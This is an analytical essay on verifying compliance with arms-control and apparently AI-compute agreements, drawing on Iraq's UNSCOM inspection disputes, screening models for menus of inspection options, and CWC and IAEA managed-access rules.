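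Saddam Hussein's fear for his safety seems to explain the inspection disputes of the 1990s better than a wish to keep others unsure whether he had weapons, though he may have had both motives. If he mainly feared for his safety, a less intrusive check that he trusted might have won his cooperation, but no check would have done so if he mainly wanted to preserve that uncertainty.

### Distrust of inspectors and equipment

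An inspected state may refuse a harmless option because it doesn't believe the option is harmless. In September 1996 Iraq's foreign minister repeated an allegation that the United States was using UNSCOM to gather military intelligence. UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, rejected the charge as baseless in a report included in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1996).

The charge later turned out to have substance. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reported that the United States had monitored the coded radio messages of Saddam Hussein's innermost security forces on and off for nearly three years, using equipment that UN inspectors had secretly installed. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that American officials called the intelligence a byproduct of the inspectors' mission and denied any joint effort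 to overthrow Saddam.

In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that, in a separate operation, American technicians had hidden antennas in equipment they installed and operated for UNSCOM, without UNSCOM's knowledge. According to Arms Control Today's summary of the report, *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the antennas intercepted microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units, which had nothing to do with banned weapons. A White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but said that everything it did was to support UNSCOM, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*. He would not comment on whether UNSCOM had known.

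If UNSCOM did not know about the antennas, even an honest inspectorate could not have given Iraq a reliable assurance. Coe and Vaynman point out that a third-party monitor could in principle avoid the conflict between transparency and security by reporting only whether a state has complied. Each side must then trust the monitor to be impartial and to keep out the other side's spies. Suspicion can also spread to other inspectorates. Crossette (1999), in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*, found that officials worried the affair would jeopardize other UN disarmament work.

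The antennas are also a reason for caution about attestation, which relies on a device instead of a visitor. A government may worry more about a sealed box that a rival helped design and that stays in a data center for years than about an inspector who leaves after a week. If the inspected state builds the box, the verifier has reason to distrust it. Joint design would help both sides. So would letting the host read every message before it leaves the building, although this works better for a one-line verdict than for a stream of encrypted data.

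A menu can ease distrust if its options do not all depend on the same people and machines. A state that distrusts foreign inspectors may accept a device it helped build, or, if it distrusts devices, may prefer inspectors its own officers can escort. But a government that believes a hostile intelligence agency has compromised every option will refuse them all, even if it is wrong.

Compliant states may also distrust a check's accuracy, as Iraq apparently did when it had sites cleaned. At a false alarm rate of 5%, a compliant state should expect one in 20 checks to wrongly find it in violation. Without a right to a second, independent check, the state might reasonably prefer the suspicion that follows a refusal to the risk of a formal finding against it.

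### Sovereignty, precedent and inability

Some governments object to the request itself. In June 1996 Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, told Ekéus that the sites UNSCOM had selected raised issues of sovereignty and national security. A menu may help when a government objects to the intrusion, because a remote check is less humiliating than foreign officials walking through a presidential palace. But a menu can't satisfy a government that denies the verifier's right to ask.

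A state may also refuse to avoid setting a precedent. A government that expects one answer to bring 20 more requests will weigh the consequences of refusing once against the burden of answering 21 times. It may then turn down an inspection that would have done it no harm. An agreement can reduce this worry by limiting how many requests a verifier may make each year.

Even a state that has decided to tell the whole truth sometimes can't answer, because nobody made the records it would need. In March 1992 Iraq disclosed that it had hidden 85 operational missiles and more than 130 warheads from UNSCOM, and said that it had secretly destroyed them the previous summer. It claimed that it had not fully recorded the destruction. UNSCOM confirmed that some of the hidden weapons and equipment were gone but could not account for everything.

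For a state with missing records, the more intrusive options may be the only useful ones. A privacy-preserving proof about a past training run needs reliable records made at the time, whereas inspectors can also examine equipment and question people. UNSCOM turned to interviews in July 1996 because Iraq had supplied too few documents to support its declaration on biological weapons. Iraq insisted on choosing who would be interviewed, and Ekéus withdrew the team. A menu should therefore include full access even if most states would prefer another option.

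A government may also fail to control the people who hold the evidence. In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) finds that Iraq's leaders had widespread difficulty getting subordinates to act as they wished. A private company that operates a data center could similarly withhold logs from its own government. But a violator could offer the same explanation after deleting its logs or telling a company not to cooperate. As with any missing record, the agreement can make failure to produce the logs a breach in itself.

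### What signing the agreement settles

Defenders of a menu can reply that a state gives up many of these reasons when it signs, because it has seen the options, bargained over them and accepted some intrusion in return for the agreement's benefits. Zanders and colleagues see consent as a fundamental difference between Iraq, where inspectors worked in a hostile political environment, and the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which agreed to cooperate with inspectors when they ratified it.

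The reply works well against concerns about sovereignty, precedent and ordinary commercial confidentiality, because a government can foresee them before it signs. A government that finds no option tolerable will also usually stay out of the agreement or negotiate an exception. Coe and Vaynman use this reasoning to explain why the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases. The states that do join should therefore have fewer innocent reasons to refuse than states in general.

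Signing an agreement removes a state's legal excuse for refusing, but not its motive. The verifier needs to know how often compliant states actually refuse, which can differ from how often they are entitled to. On June 22, 1996, Iraq signed a joint statement with UNSCOM promising immediate and unrestricted access. On July 16 it blocked an inspection team on the road to a site. In February 1998 it agreed to new procedures for presidential sites, with diplomats accompanying the inspectors, and it broke that agreement within months. These cases show that a government can still refuse access after giving up its legal grounds for doing so, but they are weak evidence about states that join an agreement freely, because Iraq made both promises under heavy pressure.

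Circumstances can also change after a state signs. A government may join when a data center serves only commercial customers and later move a military project into it. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, the amount of monitoring the state can safely accept then falls, perhaps below the minimum needed to verify compliance. A government may also discover that the verifier has been spying on it, or be unable to supply logs it promised because they no longer exist.

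### What the verifier can know

A verifier can infer little from a refusal unless it knows that the menu gives every compliant state a tolerable option. This is hard to know because a compliant state's reasons for refusing are often secret themselves. A government that explains that its data center houses a codebreaking program reveals part of what it wanted to protect, and a violator can give the same explanation.

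The United States misjudged Iraq's reasons for this kind of refusal. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts suggested that Iraq might also fear for the regime's security. Coe and Vaynman add that American intelligence concluded in 2002, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing such weapons. Analysts were not surprised to find little direct evidence, because Iraq had been so good at hiding things.

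The inspectors' suspicion was understandable. Officers of Iraq's elite Special Republican Guard had guarded hidden weapons documents until August 1995, and the Guard was linked to sites that inspectors wanted to see in 1996. When UNSCOM asked about suspicious vehicle movements near one of those sites, Iraq replied that the vehicles had been carrying concrete pillars that resembled Scud missiles.

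UNSCOM had also offered Iraq another option. Its *Chronology of Main Events* records that in June 1996 Ekéus established special procedures for sensitive sites to take account of Iraq's legitimate security concerns. An American government paper, *Why did UNSCOM Executive Director Ekeus agree to the sensitive site modalities?*, attributes the decision to his belief that he had no other way to make Iraq comply. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, yet it went on blocking inspectors. A verifier that thought the procedures had removed Iraq's innocent reasons for doing so would have become more confident that Iraq was hiding weapons.

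A compliant state might also refuse a check because it doubts that passing would do it any good. Braut-Hegghammer describes Iraq's leaders as caught between two bad choices, because further revelations about their weapons programs made it unlikely that sanctions would end, while continued denial kept the sanctions in place. A state in that position has little reason to accept even an easy and trustworthy option.

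Routine use of an option would be better evidence that a state finds it acceptable than the verifier's own opinion of the menu. If a state has accepted attestation at the same site every year, the verifier knows that the state could tolerate the option and trusted it enough to use it. A sudden refusal then needs a new explanation. The state could be hiding a forbidden training run, but it might also have started a new military project in the building or discovered a hidden antenna.

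## Designing a menu that compliant states accept and violators refuse

A violator will refuse every option on the menu if it expects to lose more by trying any of them than by refusing. The penalty for refusing therefore matters as much as the quality of the checks. The case for reading guilt into a refusal included the premise that no violator can expect to pass any option. No agreement could meet that premise literally, because every check has some chance of clearing a cheat, but a violator doesn't need to be certain of failing in order to refuse. Economists call this kind of design screening, which means offering choices so that parties reveal their private information by what they choose.

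The simple model below is an illustration, and its figures are not estimates of how any real tool performs.

### The sorting condition

Suppose that the penalty is a suspension of chip imports and that every loss is measured in months of suspension. A state that refuses every option loses R months, a state that fails a check loses F months, and a state that passes loses no imports. Accepting an option also means a loss of secrecy, which a compliant state considers as bad as losing c months of imports (c is not a refusal rate here). If c is 5, the state would be equally willing to lose five months of imports or reveal what the option reveals. As before, q is the violator's pass rate and α is the false alarm rate.

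A compliant state that accepts an option loses c for certain and F with probability α. It accepts if the total, c + αF, is less than R. A violator that accepts fails with probability 1 − q, so it expects to lose (1 − q)F, and it refuses if that is more than R. An option therefore sorts the two kinds of state when

c + αF < R < (1 − q)F

The right-hand side of the condition omits any secrets that violators would also lose by accepting. Losing those secrets would make violators more reluctant to accept, so the condition is somewhat stricter than it needs to be.

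When a menu has several options, each compliant state needs only one that satisfies the left-hand inequality, but every option must satisfy the right-hand one. A violator will look for the easiest check, so one option that fails the right-hand inequality is enough to attract it.

For some options no penalty works, because R can lie between the two sides only if c is less than (1 − q − α)F. The term in brackets is the gap between the pass rates of compliant states and violators. When that gap is zero, no penalty can separate the two groups. *Direct Implementation with Evidence* (Banerjee, Chen and Sun, 2023) gives a general version of this limit. If two situations leave everyone with the same preferences and the same available evidence, any procedure must have the same possible outcomes in both. Redrafting the menu therefore can't make up for a check that violators pass as easily as compliant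 states do.

Banerjee and colleagues also find that a very small difference in evidence can be enough, but their procedure uses fines and at least two parties who know the truth. A verifier might get closer to that setting if both the government and the company running a data center could give evidence.

### A worked example

Let F be 10 months, R be 6 months and α be 2% for every option. Of 100 suspected states, 20 are violators, 40 are compliant states with secrets at the site, and 40 are compliant states without secrets. The table compares three options, the last a sealed power meter that a violator can fool half the time. The third and fourth columns give losses in months.

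| Option | Violator's pass rate (q) | Expected loss, compliant state with secrets | Expected loss, violator | Penalties for refusal that sort them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 5% | 12 + 0.2 = 12.2 | 9.5 | None |
| Managed access | 20% | 5 + 0.2 = 5.2 | 8 | 5.2 to 8 |
| Power meter | 50% | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 | 5 | 1.2 to 5 |

If the agreement offers only full access, the 40 states without secrets accept, because they lose only 1 month in secrecy and 0.2 in expected false alarms. The 40 states with secrets would lose 12.2 months by accepting, so they refuse, and so do the 20 violators. Only 20 of the 60 refusals, or 33%, come from violators. A penalty above 12.2 months for refusing would make every state accept, but it would punish refusal more heavily than a proven violation, and states with secrets would have good reason not to sign the agreement.

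Managed access changes the result even with the same penalty. States with secrets now lose 5.2 months by answering and 6 by refusing, so they answer. Violators would expect to lose 8 months under managed access, so they still refuse, and every refusal then comes from a violator.

That 100% depends on every compliant state being able to use at least one option. If 5% of them (4 of the 80) can't, because their secrets are too sensitive or their records are missing, there are 24 refusals, of which 20 (83%) come from violators.

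The result also depends on what states believe about the checks. A state with secrets that thinks the false alarm rate of managed access is 15% rather than 2% expects to lose 6.5 months by accepting and will refuse. Publishing test results, or letting states try a check on harmless data, could make refusals more informative even if the check stayed the same.

### What a weak option does

Adding the power meter to the menu would lead all 20 violators to accept, because a violator expects to lose 5 months by trying the meter and 6 by refusing. The addition looks generous, since a state with secrets loses only 1.2 months by using the meter, but the only states that would still refuse are the four compliant ones that can't use any option. In this example, a refusal would then prove compliance, so a verifier that still treated it as a sign of guilt would always be wrong.

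The meter's results don't solve the problem. If the states without secrets still choose full access, 36 compliant states and 20 violators choose the meter. About 35 of the compliant states and 10 of the violators pass, so 22% of the states that pass are violators, up from 20% before any state chose an option.

The parties could drop the meter or improve it. When the penalty for refusal is 6 months, violators avoid any option that they would pass less than 40% of the time. The parties could also cut the penalty to, say, 4 months. Violators would then refuse again, compliant states with secrets would use the meter, and 83% of refusals would again come from violators. This would weaken deterrence, because a violator would lose only 4 months.

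A less obvious remedy is to require any state that chooses the weak option, the meter, to also accept a restriction, such as a temporary cap on power use. If the restriction sets the state back 2 months, a violator expects to lose 7 months with the meter and goes back to refusing. A compliant state with secrets loses 3.2 months, still less than the 5.2 it would lose under managed access.

*Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) studies menus of this kind. In its leading example, a drug company knows better than the regulator how likely its drug is to work. The regulator offers several contracts, each combining a standard of statistical proof with an up-front cost and a reward for passing, and the company may pick one or walk away. A company with a promising drug expects to gain more from any given contract than one with a doubtful drug,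 so the regulator can set terms that lead each company to choose the standard of proof that suits its drug. The paper proves that such a menu can perform as well as if the regulator knew what the companies know, at almost no extra financial cost.

Their model is the closest formal match to a menu of disclosure options, and its lesson is that the options should differ in their consequences as well as their tests. In the model, companies can decide only whether to take part and on what terms. They can't tamper with the data, which is too optimistic an assumption for arms control, because a violator might. A charge on the less revealing option is also hard to reconcile with rules that give all options equal status so that choosing one carries no stigma.

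### Why a harsher penalty can backfire

Raising the penalty for refusal can get more states to answer, but those states may be violators. If the menu again offers full and managed access, and R rises from 6 months to 9, violators expect to lose 8 months under managed access and 9 by refusing, so they choose managed access. Once again, the only refusals come from the four compliant states that can't answer.

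Whether this counts as failure depends on what the verifier wants. Managed access catches 16 of the 20 violators on average, and a finding from an inspection is better evidence than a refusal. Violators also expect to lose 8 months instead of 6, which is a stronger deterrent. But the other four violators are now certified as compliant, and they make up about 10% of the states that pass managed access, where none were violators before.

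Raising the penalty for refusal above 8 months doesn't deter violators any further, because they can always choose managed access and risk being caught. The increase falls only on compliant states that can't answer. Making the easiest option harder to cheat, or raising F, the penalty for a proven violation, would deter violators more. If F doubled to 20 months, any penalty for refusal between 5.4 and 16 months would separate compliant states from violators in the example. Doubling F would also double the penalty for each false alarm, so the value of this remedy depends on the false alarm rate.

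### When the penalty follows suspicion

So far the agreement has fixed R, the penalty for refusing. A verifier with discretion would be more likely to match the penalty to its suspicion. Let b be the probability that a state that refuses is a violator, which the verifier works out by Bayes' rule, and suppose the penalty is F × b. With F at 10 months, the penalty is 10 months if the verifier is certain of a violation and 5 months if b is 50%.

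A violator then loses bF by refusing and expects to lose (1 − q)F by trying the option that is easiest to cheat. It refuses only if bF is no greater than (1 − q)F, which means that

b ≤ 1 − q

If b, the verifier's belief that a refusing state is guilty, were higher than 1 − q, no violator would refuse. Every refusal would then come from a compliant state, so the correct value of b would be zero. Therefore, when some compliant states refuse, a verifier that reasons correctly can never be more than 1 − q sure that a refusing state is guilty, however suspicious it was beforehand.

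With managed access as the easiest option, q is 20% and the limit is 80%. If all 20 violators refused alongside the four compliant states, b would be 83% and the penalty would be 8.3 months. That is slightly more than the 8 months a violator expects to lose under managed access, so some violators switch to it. They stop when 16 still refuse, because violators then make up 16 of the 20 refusals, which is exactly 80%.

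| Easiest option on the menu | Limit on b | Violators that refuse | Violators that try the option | Violators the option clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access (q = 20%) | 80% | 16 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Power meter (q = 50%) | 50% | 4 | 16 | 8 |

Adding the power meter therefore does more harm than one would expect from its own errors. It lowers the highest probability of violation that any refusal can indicate from 80% to 50%. A verifier that would accuse a state only when this probability is above 75%, as in the earlier example about false accusations, could then never accuse a state because it refused.

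If every compliant state could use some option on the menu, a refusal would prove guilt and lose the state 10 months. Every violator would therefore risk managed access instead, and no state would refuse. With such a menu and a penalty based on suspicion, the verifier could learn only from the results of its checks.

The same rule can also leave the penalty too low. Suppose everyone expects compliant states with secrets to refuse, as they did when full access was the only option. Refusals then come from 20 violators and 40 compliant states, so b is 33% and a state loses only 3.3 months by refusing. A state with secrets would lose 5.2 months under managed access, so it refuses, which confirms the expectation. The same states refuse as before the menu was introduced, even though every option on it works as designed.

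### Holding the penalty fixed

A penalty fixed at 6 months avoids both problems. It is high enough that states with secrets will answer regardless of what they expect others to do, and low enough that violators will refuse rather than gamble on answering. Because the penalty doesn't rise with the probability of guilt after a refusal, that probability can exceed 1 − q, as it does in the worked example (83% and 100%).

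Keeping to a fixed penalty is hard. Once a state has refused and the verifier is 83% or even 100% sure it is a violator, a 6-month penalty looks lenient, and the other parties will want to impose the full 10 months. If violators foresee this, they will stop refusing. So the verifier has to punish a refusal less than its beliefs seem to warrant, and states have to trust it to do so.

Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, compares promises about consequences with promises about inspections. In his model, a regulator sets a pollution limit for a firm whose technology it can discover only through a costly inspection. A regulator that can bind itself only to the limits it will impose does as well as one that can also bind itself to inspect, provided that neither inspects at random. It does so by promising a limit so strict that the firm would walk away if the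 regulator skipped a required inspection. A regulator that can bind itself only to inspections never does better than this and sometimes does worse. For a compute agreement, this suggests settling the consequences of refusing, passing and failing before deciding exactly when inspectors will go in.

Ahmadzadeh assumes perfect inspections, which makes promises about them easier to replace. The firm in his model can also reject the regulator's decision, much as a state can withdraw from a treaty, and this limits any penalty. If the harm to a state from withdrawing were equivalent to only 4 months, a state with secrets would withdraw rather than accept managed access, where the harm is equivalent to 5.2 months.

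Commitment may matter less than this. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, identify a class of problems in which a decision-maker who can't commit does as well as one who can. Models of this type usually assume that people can withhold evidence but can't forge it. In the terms used here, q is zero, so the limit of 1 − q is 100% and a violator gains nothing by gambling. The result is reassuring about checks that violators can't beat, but much less so about a check that violators pass 20% of the time, or about states that would rather lose imports than secrets.

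Even a faithful verifier can't control the total penalty for a refusal, because rival governments may cut off trade or talks on their own. If their reactions add 3 months, the formal penalty has to be between 2.2 and 5 months to keep the total between 5.2 and 8. The formal penalty should therefore be well below the upper limit, especially if nobody can predict how rivals will react.

### The right to silence

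Criminal law offers a precedent for making silence less damaging than a failed lie. In *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent*, Seidmann and Stein (2000) argue that innocent people can benefit from the right to silence without using it. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham had argued that only the guilty gain from it, because innocent people want to explain themselves. Seidmann and Stein reason that if juries could treat silence as a sign of guilt, guilty suspects would make up innocent explanations, and juries would start to doubt everyone who gave one. The right leads some guilty suspects to stay silent instead of lying, which makes true accounts easier to believe.

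They illustrate this with a witness who met the suspect once, either at the crime or on one of three innocent occasions. The witness is honest but may be unable to tell the crime from one of those occasions, and a guilty suspect doesn't know which. The jury convicts if it is more than 90% sure of guilt. Suppose the other evidence puts the probability of guilt between about 69% and 77%. Without a right to silence, guilty suspects vary which of the three occasions they claim. They use the most plausible story just often enough to leave the jury exactly 90% sure when the witness can't rule it out. The same balancing holds b at 1 − q when violators divide themselves between refusing and gambling.

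Without a right to silence, an innocent suspect whose true account is the most plausible story faces a one in eight chance of conviction. With the right, the guilty keep quiet, the jury believes anyone who speaks, and that chance falls to zero. The right also doubles the guilty's chance of acquittal, from 29% to 58%. When the other evidence is weaker, only the guilty benefit from the right, and when it is stronger, the right makes no difference.

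A moderate penalty for refusal makes compliant states more believable when they pass inspection, because violators have a tolerable alternative to imitating them. In the menu example, about 10% of the states that passed managed access were violators when the penalty for refusal was 9 months, and none were when it was 6. The right to silence helps innocent suspects in the same way, but it forbids a jury to infer guilt from silence, whereas a menu lets the verifier infer a violation from refusal and limits the consequences.

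Refusal doesn't need protection when nobody can fake the test. Seidmann and Stein argue that a suspect should have no right to refuse a breath test for alcohol, because a guilty driver who takes it can't pass as sober. In the model, the upper limit on R rises toward F as q falls toward zero. If violators could almost never beat the test and every compliant state could use it, an agreement could punish refusal almost as severely as a proven violation.

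Seidmann and Stein say their argument for the right to silence applies only where conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, since otherwise silence wouldn't protect the guilty. But a government that suspects a rival may act on much weaker evidence. Their basic model also doesn't show that the right is worth having overall, because the harm from freeing more guilty people outweighs the benefit of saving innocent ones. In a variant with both serious and minor crimes, the right is worth having.

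Some evidence suggests that guilty suspects behave as the theory predicts. Seidmann and Stein report that when Britain weakened the right to silence, suspects offered more innocent explanations while the confession rate hardly changed. Seidmann (2005), in *The Effects of a Right to Silence*, develops the formal model and finds that the best available data are consistent with it and inconsistent with competing models. Yet many guilty suspects talk even when they could safely stay silent. In two American studies, only about 10% and 21% of suspects used the right. Seidmann and Stein attribute this partly to people underestimating the risk that a lie will be exposed. Some violators would probably make the same mistake and accept an option they should have refused. Refusals would then be rarer, but the verifier would have more chances to catch violators.

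### Choosing which test to offer

A menu's designer also has to decide which checks suit which states. In an early model of this problem, published in 1986, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont assumed that an informed party either can or can't pass as another type, which means that q is either zero or one. If q is zero for every option, violators refuse as long as the penalty for refusal is less than F. No penalty keeps them refusing if q is one for even a single option.

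Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, adapt an example from Green and Laffont to show that the right check for a site depends on which other sites the verifier needs to reject. Applied to data centers, the example has three kinds of site, A, B and C. Each can pass the check designed for it, but A can also pass B's check, B can pass C's, and C can pass A's. A verifier that wants to clear A and B but not C should use B's check, while one that wants to clear B and C but not A should use C's. An agreement that assigned each kind of site its own check might therefore have to revise the assignments whenever it changed what it prohibits.

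Ball and Kattwinkel replace the yes-or-no assumption with pass rates, which brings q and α into the formal theory. They also define when one test is better than another at picking out a given type of party. For example, 98% of compliant states and 20% of violators pass managed access, while 70% and 10% pass a stricter version. A verifier could lower the managed-access pass rate for compliant states to 70% by rejecting 29% of passes at random, but 14% of violators would still pass, compared with 10% under the stricter test. So managed access isn't better in their sense. The stricter test isn't better either, because raising its pass rate for compliant states to 98% would mean accepting 93% of failures at random, and 94% of violators would then pass.

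The sorting condition leaves far more room for error in setting the penalty for refusal under ordinary managed access than under the stricter version. If a state with secrets loses 5 months under either version, the penalty can be anywhere between 5.2 and 8 months under ordinary managed access, but must be between 8 and 9 under the stricter one.

Ball and Kattwinkel prove that when every type of party has a test that is best at identifying it, a designer loses nothing by always using that test. Under their theorem, the designer in the worked example would choose full access for everyone, because it has the same false alarm rate as the other options and the lowest pass rate for violators. But their model assumes that parties lose nothing by taking a test, and the loss of secrecy is the main reason for having a menu. Their ranking is a good guide to choosing between two options that reveal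 about the same amount.

They also assume that anyone can fail a test on purpose and that nobody can tell deliberate failure from genuine failure. Similarly, a violating state could accept managed access and then claim to have lost the keys to a server room, or supply unreadable logs. If an inconclusive check is penalized less than a refusal, violators will prefer to accept and stall. An agreement should therefore penalize an inconclusive result that the host could have prevented at least as heavily as a refusal, even though this will sometimes punish a state for a genuine breakdown.

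Bull and Watson (2002), in *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design*, find that the parties can settle everything in a one-step procedure under a condition called evidentiary normality, which roughly means that each party can present all its evidence at once. Without it, the designer may need a three-stage procedure. A state with secrets can't present all its evidence at once, so there is a case for a sequence of claims, requests and answers instead of one demand for proof.

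### Presumption, timing and hidden options

A procedure of this kind needs a default for states that don't respond. Kattwinkel and Knoepfle (2019), in *Costless Information and Costly Verification*, consider a decision-maker who has some private evidence and can discover the truth at a cost. The other party always wants the same decision, as a defendant always wants an acquittal. Under the best procedure, the decision-maker grants what the other party wants if the evidence is favorable enough, and otherwise refuses unless the other party appeals. The decision-maker investigates every appeal. In the data center case, unremarkable power readings would close the matter, and suspicious ones would create a presumption of violation that the state could rebut by choosing an option from the menu.

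This default treats a party that doesn't appeal as harshly as one that appeals and loses, so R equals F. That is safe in the model because investigations are perfect and appealing carries no burden. Under managed access, if violators passed 20% of the time, all violators would appeal and a fifth would win.

Kattwinkel and Knoepfle also conclude that the decision-maker loses nothing by revealing its evidence before the other party responds. In one of their examples, a judge can halve the expected cost of trials by concealing the results of a pretrial investigation, but can save just as much without concealing them by changing which defendants go free. This supports showing a suspected state the power readings, but the argument depends heavily on perfect investigations. Guilty suspects in Seidmann and Stein's model avoid lying because they don't know what the witness will say, and a violator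 that knew exactly what the verifier had seen could prepare a story to fit. When a violator can sometimes beat the checks, the verifier should disclose enough for a compliant state to understand the concern, but it has reason to withhold details that would help a violator.

*When to Request Evidence?* (Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez, 2026) points out that when nobody has asked for a test, a party that hides a bad result looks the same as one that never took the test. American transplant centers take advantage of this. They promptly report test results that move a patient up the waiting list for a liver, but wait until the deadline to report those that move a patient down. A state's silence between scheduled checks should therefore carry little weight, and only rejecting a specific request should count as a refusal.

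In their model, it is often best to request new evidence when earlier reports favored the party that supplied them. The transplant rules do something similar, requiring patients with the highest priority to renew their results every seven days and others as seldom as once a year. For data centers, this would mean requesting new evidence from sites that recently passed as well as from those that look suspicious. A site's use can change, and an operator with a good result on file has little reason to volunteer a worse one. The model assumes that nobody can falsify evidence, so it covers hiding bad results but not faking good ones.

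The four compliant states that could use no option pose a different problem, because any state can claim to be one of them. In *Screening for Choice Sets*, Gan and Li (2026) study a party that privately knows which options are feasible and can conceal some of them. The decision-maker can check any option the party reveals but can't discover the hidden ones. To deter concealment, the decision-maker commits in advance to giving a party that hides options the worst outcome available without them. A party with more options must also never do worse by revealing them all. By that standard, a state that says it can use no option should bear the full penalty for refusal, and a state that could use either managed access or the power meter shouldn't gain by claiming it can use only the meter.

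Gan and Li assume that feasible options are nested, so that a more capable party can do everything a less capable one can, and more. This roughly holds when secrecy is the only obstacle, since a state that can tolerate full access can usually tolerate managed access too. It fails when states face different obstacles. A state with missing records may be able to allow an inspection but not provide a proof, while a state with a military program in the building may be able to provide the proof but not allow the inspection. Neither can do everything the other can, so the verifier can't rank them by what they offer. It would have to judge each excuse on its own evidence, which is easier if every state has declared, before any dispute, which options each of its sites can use.

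## Managed access and alternative means in existing treaties

Three agreements let an accused state answer in more than one way. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows a host state to shield secrets from inspectors who arrive at short notice. The Additional Protocol, a model agreement that widens the powers of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), has similar rules for nuclear inspections. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran combined such options with a deadline. All three limit a state's freedom to refuse, but a refusal does not prove a violation under any of them.

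### Shielding under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention may request a challenge inspection of a site in another party's territory where it suspects a breach. The convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), carries out the inspection, and the host has no right to refuse it. The OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member states, can block a frivolous or abusive request, but only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

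The host can negotiate over how much the inspection team sees. Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires the host to allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to any constitutional limits on searches, but lets it take the measures necessary to protect national security. The host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. It may also restrict sample analysis to testing for chemicals listed in the convention or their breakdown products, so that inspectors can check for these without learning what else the plant makes.

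The annex forbids a host from using these rights to conceal a violation. This rule has little force on its own, because inspectors can't see what is behind a cover, but two duties give it some practical effect. A host that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to clear up the concern by alternative means. It must also try to show that whatever it shielded is unrelated to the accusation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

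Both duties require only a reasonable effort, which the annex doesn't define, so a host that makes one and fails has not broken them. A violator can therefore offer one unhelpful alternative after another and still appear cooperative. The convention has no fixed penalty for inconclusive inspections to discourage this.

Under random selective access, one of the listed techniques, the host asks inspectors to enter only a certain share of the buildings, and the inspectors choose which. Suppose a site has 20 buildings and inspectors enter five at random. If all the evidence is in one building, they miss it 75% of the time, which is the violator's pass rate, q. If four buildings contain evidence, q falls to 28%. The technique therefore works well against violations that leave traces in many places. But it protects a lawful secret in a single building exactly as well as it protects evidence in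 a single building, so it cannot favor the compliant state when the secret and the evidence would each fit in one building.

Other rules in the annex address a host's distrust of the inspectors. The team may not include nationals of the accusing or the accused state. It must start with the least intrusive procedures it considers acceptable and may not seek unrelated information. The accusing state may send an observer. The host may refuse to admit the observer, but the final report must then record the refusal.

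Under the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the inspectors' report must also assess how much access and cooperation the host gave them, and how far this allowed them to do their job, alongside their factual findings. If a host refuses to uncover a machine, the inspectors therefore report the refusal to the Executive Council as a fact about the inspection, but they don't have to say what it implies. The Council considers whether a violation occurred, and no rule sets how much weight it should give the refusal.

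### From arrival to access

The host learns which site the team wants to visit at least 12 hours before the team's planned arrival. For a site that the host has never declared, the annex sets these outer limits:

| Time after the team enters the country | What the host must have done |
|---|---|
| 12 hours | Begun recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours | Accepted the boundary in the request or proposed a wider one |
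| 36 hours | Brought the team to the site |
| 108 hours | Given the team access inside the boundary in the request |

Talks at the site about its boundary can take up to 72 of the 108 hours. If the talks fail, the host's wider boundary becomes final, but the host still owes access inside the original one, so stalling can gain it three days at most. As soon as inspectors reach the boundary, and while they wait for access, they may log traffic, search departing vehicles under managed access, and take air, soil and effluent samples from a strip up to 50 meters wide around the site. The whole inspection may last 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees.

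The host must bring the team to a declared facility within 24 hours, and for most kinds of declared facility the opening briefing may delay access by no more than another three hours. Declaring a site in advance therefore shortens the maximum wait from 108 hours to about 27.

A wait of four and a half days does less harm to a search for chemicals, which can leave residues in soil and drains, than it would to an inspection of a data center, where an operator could delete logs in minutes. The exit rules would also work poorly at a data center, because inspectors may not search people or personal cars leaving the site, and either could carry out a drive holding an AI model's weights.

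### "Other means" in the Additional Protocol

Under its basic safeguards agreements, the IAEA mainly accounts for nuclear material that states have declared. The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program in 1991 showed how much this could miss, and the agency sought wider access. An IAEA record of the negotiations describes the need to balance that access against states' legitimate interests and constitutional obligations. The agency's board approved the resulting model protocol in 1997, and states adopt it by signing individual protocols.

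How much access a state must allow depends on the place. It must let inspectors into the site of a nuclear facility. Under Article 5, a state that is "unable" to give access to certain other places, such as a factory that makes centrifuge parts, must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency without delay "through other means". Anywhere else in the country, the agency may ask to take environmental samples, and a state that can't allow this may offer adjacent locations or other means. If the samples don't resolve the question, inspectors may then look around the location and use radiation detectors.

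The word "unable" excludes a state that could give access but would rather not. In practice, inability is hard to tell from unwillingness, because a government can often point to a private owner, a court order or a safety rule, and the protocol doesn't say who decides whether the obstacle is real.

Article 7 of the Model Additional Protocol entitles a state to managed access on request for three purposes: to prevent the spread of information useful for making nuclear weapons, to meet safety and security requirements at the site, and to protect commercial secrets. It does not cover military secrets in general. In its own protocol, the United States reserved the right to exclude activities of direct national security significance. It could do so because the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as having nuclear weapons, including the United States, choose which parts of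 the model to accept.

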